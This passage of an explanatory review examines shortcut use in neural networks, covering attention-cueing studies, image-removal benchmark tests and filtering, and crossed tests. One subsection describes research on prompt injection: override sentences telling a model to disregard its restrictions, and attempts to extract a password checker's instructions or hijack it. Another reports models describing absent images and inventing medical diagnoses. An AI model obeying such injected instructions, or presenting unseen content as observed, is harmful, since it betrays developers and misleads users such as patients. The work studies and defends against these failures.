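Srivastava and colleagues then looked for the same types of response in midbrain recordings from mice doing a cueing task, taken from Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022), *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*. The 2022 paper had reported that the cue increased activity for the cued location and did not suppress it for the uncued one. The new analysis also found cells that the cue inhibited, cells that added up the two locations and location-opponent cells, but none of the mixed type. UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025) presents this as a successful prediction. The networks were useful for identifying which responses to look for. But a cell can respond to two locations in only a few ways, so finding most of them in existing recordings is modest evidence that mice and networks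 solve the task in the same way.

### Cues in words

People can also follow a spoken instruction, which, unlike a box around the target, is not part of the picture. *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) tested a network with phrases such as "attend left" and "monitor 3 o'clock". The network processed the image with convolutional layers and the phrase with a language model that other researchers had trained, then combined the results. The language model is a transformer and so has attention layers, but they operate only on the words and cannot select part of the image.

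In the first version, which had two possible locations and a cue that was valid 80% of the time, people's target detection rate was 10.2 percentage points higher after valid cues than after invalid ones, and the network's was 9.8 points higher. People and the network both benefited more from direct phrases such as "focus left" than from negative ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock".

In a later version with four locations, the difference grew to 34.7 points for 11 people and 22.3 points for ten copies of the network. The formula predicts some growth. With two locations, the cued one has four times the weight of the other. With four, the other three share the remaining 20%, so the cued one has 12 times the weight of each. The target was also tilted slightly more in this version. Skaza and colleagues found no significant difference between people and the network, though with only 11 people they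 could easily have missed one. They also observed that people behaved as if the cue were valid more than 90% of the time, while the network's weighting was closer to optimal. If that holds in larger samples, it is evidence against the idea that human attention is simply the optimal use of a cue.

The network also responded to cues that had not appeared in its training, because the language model had learned from a great deal of other text which words have similar meanings. A network with only the filters it learned for a box could not have done this.

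### Whether learned cue use counts as attention

One view is that these networks only imitate attention by exploiting a correlation. Chapman and Denison emphasise that people can attend to a place before they know what will appear there, and can act on an earlier instruction. A unit that responds to a box and a line together cannot do either, because it needs both to be present. On this view, the cueing effect shows that the network learned how boxes and lines go together in its training images, and calling this "attention" adds nothing to the explanation.

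Srivastava and colleagues take roughly the opposite view and doubt that these effects require a limited resource. If people, networks and an ideal observer all show the same effects, the simplest explanation may be that they all use an informative cue well. This would also help explain why archerfish and fruit flies, which have no neocortex, show cueing effects. A parallel claim in philosophy is that the effects of attention are a by-product of expectation. *Cognitive Penetration and Attention* replies that an attentional command can still be distinguished from its effects, and that the weights in computational models are naturally understood as such commands. By that standard, the 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula could count as attention.

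Attention in animals evidently depends on training too, so a network's having to learn the effect isn't a good reason to dismiss it. In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026) showed the same sequence of images to three groups of mice but rewarded them under different rules. Cells in the deeper layers of the superior colliculus, the midbrain region in the earlier recordings, responded to the onset of the cue only in mice that had learned that the images mattered. The disagreement is therefore about what the animal or network can do after learning.

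Changing the validity of the cue after training would test this. A feedforward network with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same image, however common that kind of image becomes, so its cueing effect would stay the same size even if the cue became misleading. In the example with detectors, the rule learned at 80% validity would score 62.5% at 50% validity and 55% at 20%, while the best rules would score 68.75% and 70%. People told that the cue would now usually be wrong should be able to favour the other side almost immediately. The comparison has to use the first few trials after the change, because the network would also adapt with enough further training.

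The size of the cueing effect at different validities is less informative if the network has been able to learn each one. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) reports a strong effect when the cue was always valid and almost none at 25% validity, where a cue to one of four positions carries no information. That network has attention built in, but an ideal observer without it would show the same decline. A network trained on many validities and given the current one as an input would also adjust at once, at least within the range it had seen. The complaint about inflexibility would then be much weaker.

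A test for selective processing needs to remove any advantage that a cue gives to the decision. A response cue does this because it comes later and identifies with certainty the location to report on. In the formula, that location then gets a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The detector there is right 75% of the time whether or not the earlier cue pointed to it, so the formula gives no cueing effect. People still do better at the attended location, but Srivastava and colleagues accept that a convolutional network trained on this task probably would not. If a network did, that would be much stronger evidence of selective attention than any of the three classic patterns.

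Brain measurements also suggest that human attention affects more than the decision. In Vision Sciences Society's *Selective Visual Attention, Alive and Well!* (2025), Marisa Carrasco and colleagues write that involuntary attention, the kind a sudden stimulus attracts, changed activity in visual areas when the cue came before the image but not when it came after. Briefly disrupting the earliest visual areas with magnetic stimulation eliminated the effect of involuntary attention on behaviour.

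The human cueing effect is probably a mixture of better detection and greater readiness to report. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* separated the two in a task where changes were more likely at a cued location. Ordinary cueing tasks combine them, so the networks' success on those tasks suggests that learned weighting accounts for some of what psychologists have credited to attention. It does not explain the benefit that people retain with a response cue.

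## Tests that remove the input

In the cueing task, a network that followed the box and ignored the line would have scored only 50%, so a higher score showed that it had used the line. Tests of larger models often lack this safeguard, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. An input-removal test checks for this by scoring the model without the image, passage or other required input.

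Early examples come from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Although the correct answer is supposed to depend on both sentences, the classifiers did significantly better on six of ten datasets than always giving the most common answer. Word choice and grammar may have helped. For example, if the people who wrote the hypotheses often used "not" to make a contradiction, a classifier could predict the label from that word alone. Such baselines remain in use, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). The counterpart in visual question answering is a question-only baseline, which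 must answer questions such as "What colour is the banana?" without the picture.

Researchers can train a new model on incomplete inputs, as in the 2018 work, to measure how well the remaining data predict the answers. They can also take a model trained on complete inputs and remove the image or passage only at test time, to see what the model does without it. A new classifier can learn to predict a dataset's answers from incomplete inputs even if no existing model uses that shortcut.

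### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran both kinds of test on images. They first gave four commercial models from 2025 (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, while Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. The others are VQA-RAD, with yes/no questions about medical scans, MicroVQA, on microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM, on expert medicine. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so even without an image it told the model to answer from one. Asadi and colleagues call this "mirage mode" and define a mirage score:

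$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. This is inconsistent with counts elsewhere in the paper. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The discrepancy may come from separate runs.

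Some of this success probably depends on the models' familiarity with the benchmarks. The prompts named the dataset, which raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the models have learned the patterns of public datasets, and perhaps some of the test questions.

A further test used 200 open-ended questions about images that did not exist, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every model tested answered, on average, over 60% of the questions as if it could see an image. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* gives rates for individual models, including 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100%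 for most models.

The replies could be very detailed. When asked to identify a celestial object, one model chose Saturn because of its rings, another Mars because of its polar ice cap, and a third the Moon because of its dark plains. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report with separate findings and impression sections. In the benchmark tests, the models' written reasoning also described absent images, and Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between these descriptions and those of real images. A reasoning trace that refers to an image is therefore poor evidence that the model examined it. A detail the model could only have obtained from the real image would be better evidence.

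Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro about five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The diagnoses it invented tended towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A clinic patient whose photograph failed to upload might receive one of these diagnoses and be harmed as a result.

In the other kind of test, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the commercial models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, concluded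 from this result that something is "deeply wrong". The benchmark is certainly flawed, because its questions and answer options alone allow a better score than radiologists get from the images. But the commercial models and the radiologists had not trained on 100,000 of these questions, so the result doesn't show that they use the same clues in the text.

### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with mirage mode in GPT-5.1. The only difference was an extra instruction in guess mode, saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guess mode in five, and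 the same in two.

Benchmark designers who test in guess mode can miss questions that a model is able to answer without the image. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 (48%) in mirage mode, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues go further and suggest that the model has two modes, and that only mirage mode uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. The evidence for this is weaker because they compared the modes in only one model, and the extra instruction may only have made it more cautious, or confused it by contradicting the order to answer from the image. They acknowledge that they didn't identify the internal mechanism.

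### Subtracting chance

The mirage score gives a model credit for lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses without them gets a mirage score of 0.83, although its guesses contain no information. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level, c, from both accuracies:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

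Correction can reveal a large difference between benchmarks whose uncorrected ratios are similar. A 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text had uncorrected ratios of 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. After correction, they were 0.27 and 0.66.

Asadi and colleagues don't make this correction, but it can be made from their counts for MedXpertQA-MM. Each question has five options, so c is 20%. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images, or 43.85%, and scored 65.5% with them. Subtracting 20 points from each score gives 23.85 and 45.5, a ratio of 0.52. The two ratios in the table were calculated for this report from the published accuracies and counts.

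| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 keeps half of its advantage over guessing, which is a lot for a test that is supposed to require images. Gemini-3-Pro scored highest of the three models with images and lowest without them, so better guessing from the text does not explain its higher score.

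The chance level can be misleading when some answers are more common than others. In October 2026, researchers tested models on questions about computer-generated block objects and found that removing the images sharply reduced accuracy on some tasks but hardly changed it on others. When asked without images how many floors of an object were visible, three models always answered 3 and were right 43% of the time. The researchers also turned a question about volume into a multiple-choice question in which the correct answer was always the third of five options. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images by always choosing the third option. A fair baseline for such tasks is the score of the best constant answer, which the 2018 researchers also used for their hypothesis-only classifiers.

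The result also depends on how the image is removed. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs each question with two images that require opposite answers, so a model that gives the same valid answer to both scores exactly 50%. Five models did this when the image was plain grey. With no image at all, however, GPT-4o mostly failed to answer in the required format, and it scored 0% when the question contained no hint. Images therefore seemed to add 65.6 points to its score compared with no image, but only 15.6 compared with a grey one. Most of the larger figure reflects whether the model followed the format.

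Tests of newer models confirm that benchmarks differ widely in how much they depend on images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 4,751 questions from ten sources. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the models averaged 12% without images and 89% with them. On ReXVQA they averaged 61% and 74%, and on MedXpertQA-MM 41% and 43%. They pointed out that the image was missing in 43% of the DocVQA questions but only 3% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions, so they were more likely to mention this when they couldn't guess the answer.

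On MedXpertQA-MM, images added almost nothing to the scores of the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Asadi and colleagues found that images added 22 points for GPT-5.1 and 40 for Gemini-3-Pro, but their models could reason at length, whereas Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, so there is little usable evidence about that model. A benchmark's mirage score depends on the model and the test conditions.

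### Filtering out the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer. They run every model under comparison without images and discard each question that at least one of them answers correctly. They then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional extra step trains a text-only model to find more questions to discard. Without that step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark:

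| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

A filter that discards a question after a single correct answer will discard many questions because of luck. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of five-option questions. With five models, this would rise to 67%. B-Clean removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, so its models clearly did better than guessing, but random guesses alone would have removed almost half the questions.

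Ahmed and colleagues raised the same objection. With their five models, the rule flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that random guessing would flag. On yes/no questions the figures were 86% and 97%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how guessable the questions are. The rule flagged only 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, but that figure is more informative because a random guess is very unlikely to answer one correctly.

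The scores after filtering are also hard to interpret, because B-Clean selects questions on which the models' guesses were wrong. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image for half of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 60%. If it makes the same guesses with and without the image, filtering removes every question it guessed correctly, and its score falls to 50%, although its use of images hasn't changed.

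The filter can also discard questions where the image was essential. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro was right on about 717 questions with images and 335 without, so the images must have corrected its answer on at least 382. It was right on only about 56 of the 240 questions that B-Clean kept, so B-Clean discarded at least 326 of the questions where images had corrected Gemini-3-Pro's answer. It discarded them because another model had got them right without images. The remaining questions may be the hardest ones, since all three models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing on them.

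Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they see as a sign that guessing had inflated the original scores. But only GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places, and Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering. The new differences between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so they could be due to chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

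Other filters are less sensitive to luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if the models' average score on it without images is at least two thirds. Three random guessers would reach that score on about 10% of five-option questions, and a larger group would reach it less often. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) counts a correct answer as luck if the model gave every option a probability below 65%. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) discards a question after one correct answer, but it first excludes yes/no and either/or questions, so lucky guesses are rare.

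### Success without the input

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model asked about a chest X-ray that isn't attached might answer "pneumonia" because most such questions are about pneumonia. If it then receives an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, it gives the same answer, and the image appears to make no difference. But it might answer "normal" if the X-ray showed healthy lungs. Detecting this reliance on the image's content requires replacing the image with a different one, rather than only removing it.

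The mirage score is therefore an upper limit. GPT-5.1 answered about 1,310 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly with images and 877 without. Apart from random variation between runs, at least 433 of its correct answers, or a third, depended on having the image. The other two thirds could have come from the text, the image or both. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats its labels for mirages that occur when an image is present as a behavioural proxy, because such mirages can't be observed directly from the output.

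Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a language model trained on complete inputs ignores the context in inference datasets where the hypothesis often gives away the label. They edited the contexts in two such datasets by hand so that the correct label no longer matched what the hypothesis alone suggested. A model that saw only the hypothesis was bound to fail on these examples, but RoBERTa-base, trained on complete inputs, got most of them right. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high score from a partial-input baseline (a model that sees only part of the input) is a warning that other models might ignore the context, but doesn't prove that they do.

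Their reassuring result comes from one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also used altered examples and found that models trained on complete inputs may still rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data. Each combination of model and task therefore needs its own test of whether the model takes an available shortcut.

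*PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) is an extreme case. It tests whether models can tell a sarcastic caption from one that simply doesn't match its image, and a classifier trained on the captions alone scored 99.6%. Yet three of the four models tested on images and captions, with no training on this dataset, correctly classified both captions for the same image in only 7% to 13% of cases, where random guessing would give 25%. These three rarely recognised sarcasm at all, so they evidently did not use the clues that the classifier had learned. A shortcut that training can find is therefore not necessarily one that other models use, and this caution also applies to the text-only model that outperformed radiologists.

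Ahmed and colleagues explain mathematically why training can leave this question open. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. They compare the lowest possible training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}$, with the lowest loss available to a model that ignores the image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The term on the right is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording predicts the answer as well as the punctuation did in the review example, and the image always determines the answer, the image can reduce the loss by only 0.29 bits per question. Training then favors using the image only slightly, and the equation doesn't determine which of the two models training will produce.

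Ahmed and colleagues also point out that standard training data contain no missing images, so the loss doesn't specify what a model should do without one. They trained ten openly available models to decline to answer when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. Before this training, the models answered 45% to 88% of such questions as if the image were valid. Afterward, they did so for 3% to 18%. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the rate fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the correct images changed by no more than one point. A model's tendency to answer without an image thus seems largely separate from its accuracy with one. However, in four runs, one of the models also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions with valid images.

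Further training without images can improve a model's answers to questions with images. Ye and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a grey rectangle. On new problems with real diagrams, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 30%, compared with 41% for a version trained on real diagrams. When tested without images, it improved by only about three points. The model's reliance on images at test time was therefore not evidence that it had learned from images in this phase of training.

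### Failure without the input

A low score without the input is equally inconclusive. Feng and colleagues (2019) warned in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain other shortcuts even when partial-input baselines do badly. Suppose a hypothesis follows from its premise whenever both sentences end with the same punctuation mark, and does not follow when the marks differ. If the two marks are equally common, neither sentence alone gives any information about the answer, so a hypothesis-only classifier scores 50%, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% by comparing their last characters.

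A simpler problem with images is that removing one also removes any surface cues in it. The pneumonia detector, for example, would have failed without the X-rays, even though it was using them to identify the hospital.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of a set of questions correctly with images, but only 5% to 9% without them. They also scored about 1% to 9% without images on reworded versions of the questions. These results show that the six models needed the images. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that textual priors, meaning expectations formed from the text alone, cannot answer these questions, because a model trained on the question texts, like the one that learned ReXVQA, might still find clues in them. The six models could also have used the background of each image instead of the object in question.

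Whether a model fails can also depend on the questions. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models given only visual noise scored over 95% on average on ordinary items but did significantly worse on items that defy common sense. Knowing what usually appears in pictures was enough for the ordinary items. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions but scored zero when it had to read the coordinates of a named point in a plot. A claim that a model "doesn't need the image" is therefore incomplete without the questions it applies to.

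### Removing part of the image

Removing only part of an image can show more precisely what a model needs. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without any image, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models used the images. Yet randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Blacking out part of the picture or mixing it with noise also hurt performance less than the severity of the change would suggest.

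Lan and colleagues conclude that POPE scores exaggerate how well models use fine visual detail. But their token-deletion test is weak evidence for this. If an object covers 20 tokens, randomly deleting 75% of the image's tokens has about a 0.3% chance of removing all 20, so almost every object of that size would keep at least one. Lan and colleagues also note that each token may already contain information from other parts of the image, because they deleted the tokens after an earlier part of the model had processed the whole image.

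They therefore covered the object itself. When the object was in the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B said it was there 96% of the time with nothing covered, 90% when a black mask covered the object's exact shape, and 74% when a black box also covered the area around it. For Molmo-7B the figures were 94%, 67% and 46%. The exact mask left the outline visible, and a black glove-shaped patch on a baseball player's hand is still good evidence of a glove. A "yes" in that case could be a sensible inference from the rest of the scene. The further drop with the box confirms that the models used the outline or the immediate surroundings.

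Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, so it can hide a loss of confidence. Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin:

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin Δ is positive. If Δ falls from 5 to 1, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" drops from 99% to 73%, but the answer and the accuracy stay the same. Covering the object reduced the margins, but they remained well above those without an image. The models thus relied on the object more than their answers showed, but they also used the rest of the scene.

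A further experiment added "unknown" as an answer. Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it for 78% and 81% of questions when heavy noise covered the image. Four of the other five models rarely or never chose it in any condition, and the fifth chose it for 16% of questions under noise. At least in Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B, an unreadable image apparently led to doubt but a missing one did not. This fits the confident descriptions that Asadi and colleagues obtained without images, and is another reason not to treat different ways of removing an image as interchangeable.

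In their strongest test, Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one. This made the correct answer clearly "no", whereas a black mask leaves some doubt. The six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model, had the highest rate, and the three Qwen3 models ranged from 27% to 35%. Since these models had answered "yes" for at least 93% of the original pictures, replacing the object must have changed many of their answers. The remaining errors suggest that the rest of the scene can outweigh the object, although the image generator used to edit the pictures may have left traces of the original.

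## Tests that set the cue against the content

When Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a picture with an unrelated one, the new object and the rest of the scene suggested different answers. A crossed test deliberately creates this kind of conflict while leaving the input complete.

The review example shows the advantage over an ordinary test. Let p₊₊ be the probability that a model answers "favourable" when both the text and the punctuation are favourable, and p₋₋ the probability when both are unfavourable. Let p₋₊ be the probability when the text is unfavourable but ends in an exclamation mark. Then

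$$p_{++}-p_{--}=(p_{++}-p_{-+})+(p_{-+}-p_{--})$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the text, and the second is the effect of changing only the punctuation. Reviews whose text and punctuation agree give only the total of these effects. If p₊₊ is 98% and p₋₋ is 2%, the model scores 98% on those reviews and the total is 96 points. If p₋₊ is 90%, the text accounts for 8 of those points and the punctuation for 88. If p₋₊ is 5%, the text accounts for 93 and the punctuation for 3.

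Removing the text shows only what the model does with the punctuation alone. A crossed test, in which the punctuation and the text point to different answers, shows which of the two determines the model's answer when it has both. However, researchers have to suspect a particular cue before they can test it. A wrong answer is also good evidence of a shortcut only if it is the answer the cue suggests and the content has a clear right answer.

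### Who is speaking

An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, called the system message, and the user's text into one input, with markers between them. The model should treat the two differently. A translation service, for example, should translate a user's question instead of answering it. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that seem to have learned this distinction really base it on who wrote the text.

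The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give system messages priority over user text. Their 50 test cases covered ten fields, including finance and law. In each case, the system message told the model to refuse a certain kind of request, and the user made such a request. The researchers then added a sentence to either the user's text or the system message, telling the model to disregard its restrictions. The sentence should have more effect in the system message, because developers, unlike users, are entitled to lift restrictions.

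The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's text and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The fine-tuned model may have learned to refuse whenever it encounters such a sentence, whoever wrote it. But the system message prohibited every request in the experiment, so a model that had become more inclined to refuse generally would produce the same figures. It is also unclear what a model should do when a system message both imposes a restriction and lifts it.

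The main experiments avoid these problems because the user's text is always material to work on, never an instruction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In one, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?", so the right output is "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model as a password checker, with user texts that tried to extract its instructions or gain access. The model handled at most 10% of these attempts correctly before fine-tuning and between 33% and 90% afterwards, depending on the collection of attempts.

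To find out what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues swapped the system message and the user's text in held-out examples. A model that goes by role should then carry out the text moved into the system message, but the outputs stayed largely the same, though they give no figure for this. They conclude that the model had learned which types of task usually appear as instructions, such as grammar checking, and carried these out wherever they appeared.

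Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model much better at resisting the attempts, but another shortcut remained. System messages often begin with general remarks, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant. When such remarks came before the main instruction, the model often followed the user's text instead. In a simplified test, the system message called for a yes or no answer and the user's text was written to elicit a different word. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first general remarks were inserted before the main instruction. Remarks placed after it did much less harm.

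The inserted remarks changed both the meaning of the system message and the distance between its main instruction and the start of the input. To isolate the effect of distance, Wang and colleagues kept every word and marker the same and changed only the position numbers, which a transformer uses to locate each token. The further they shifted the main instruction's numbers from the start, the less the model treated that text as an instruction. The shift left a gap in the numbering that was unfamiliar to the model and might have caused errors by itself, but inserting empty tokens, which leaves no gap, had a similar effect. The model had evidently learned to prioritize whatever came near the start.

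Their repair also uses position numbers. If the last token of the system message is at position k, the first token of the user's text gets the number

$$k+1+d$$

where d is a fixed gap. With k at 40 and d at 512, the user's text starts at 553. The order within each part stays the same, and every user token now has a number that sets it apart from the system message. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct handled the attempts correctly after different kinds of training.

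| Collection of attempts | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | Original examples with a gap | Swapped examples added, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap improved results on two collections, barely changed them on the last, and made them slightly worse on the first. The swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on all four. Wang and colleagues argue that such examples remove only one shortcut at a time, and the failure with opening remarks supports this. With the two combined, both Llama and a second model, Gemma-2-9b, did better on every collection than with the swapped examples alone. The gap had little effect on ordinary password questions, where accuracy was 96% or 97% with it and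 98% without. However, the results come from two fairly small models from 2024 and from a setting in which, unlike in most chat applications, users never give legitimate instructions.

More recent work suggests that role markers influence models, but less than they should. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the role that models assign to a text depends more on its style than on its markers. But *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same wrong statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role markers and found that the marker alone changed how often models pointed out the error.

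### What is being asked

A sentence's grammatical pattern can also become a cue for its subject. If questions about geography usually have one pattern and questions about food another, a model can guess the subject without understanding the words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines such a pattern, or template, as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. Models that answer "France" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has roughly the same pattern but no meaning.

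In a controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 language model on 21,606 statements about 17 kinds of fact, covering places, people, organisations and creative works, among others. Each kind of fact had its own template with deliberately neutral wording, such as X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y, and the model had to supply Y. The crossed test put a pair such as Paris and France into the template of a different subject area, such as genres.

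They also reworded each template. The table uses the question about Paris to illustrate the five versions and gives the accuracy of the largest model (13 billion parameters) on the neutral statements.

| Version | Example | Own template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
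| Disfluent (random words, same pattern) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase (same meaning, new pattern) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

With the exact wording, the smaller models lost 41 and 51 points when the template came from another area, and the largest lost 54, so size didn't help. Some of the errors also fit the borrowed template. For example, when Catalonia appeared in the template that had been paired with types of things, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain".

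"Province" isn't obviously wrong, however. Catalonia has a fundamental association with many things, and the template was the main indication during training of which one to name. A model that learned what each template stood for was doing much of what the training required. The experiment shows that a grammatical pattern can acquire a meaning of its own, but it is weaker evidence that the models ignored the sentence's real meaning. The antonyms have a similar problem, since one of them describes two things as "perceived to lack a superficial detachment", and things that lack detachment are still connected.

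Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions used to train language models. They paired each input with many templates. They counted a template as belonging to the input's own area if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as foreign if it didn't. On Sentiment140, a task about the mood of short messages, accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% for templates from the input's own area to 48% for foreign ones in OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% in GPT-4o-mini, and from 69% to 36% in GPT-4o.

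This way of sorting templates could produce the difference by itself. If a model fails on a template because the wording is confusing, it will probably also fail on synonyms of that wording, whatever subject the template usually goes with. The drop therefore shows that the models are sensitive to phrasing, but not that they associate phrasing with subject areas. To test for that association, researchers would need to assign the templates to areas before seeing the models' answers, as in the experiment with neutral statements.

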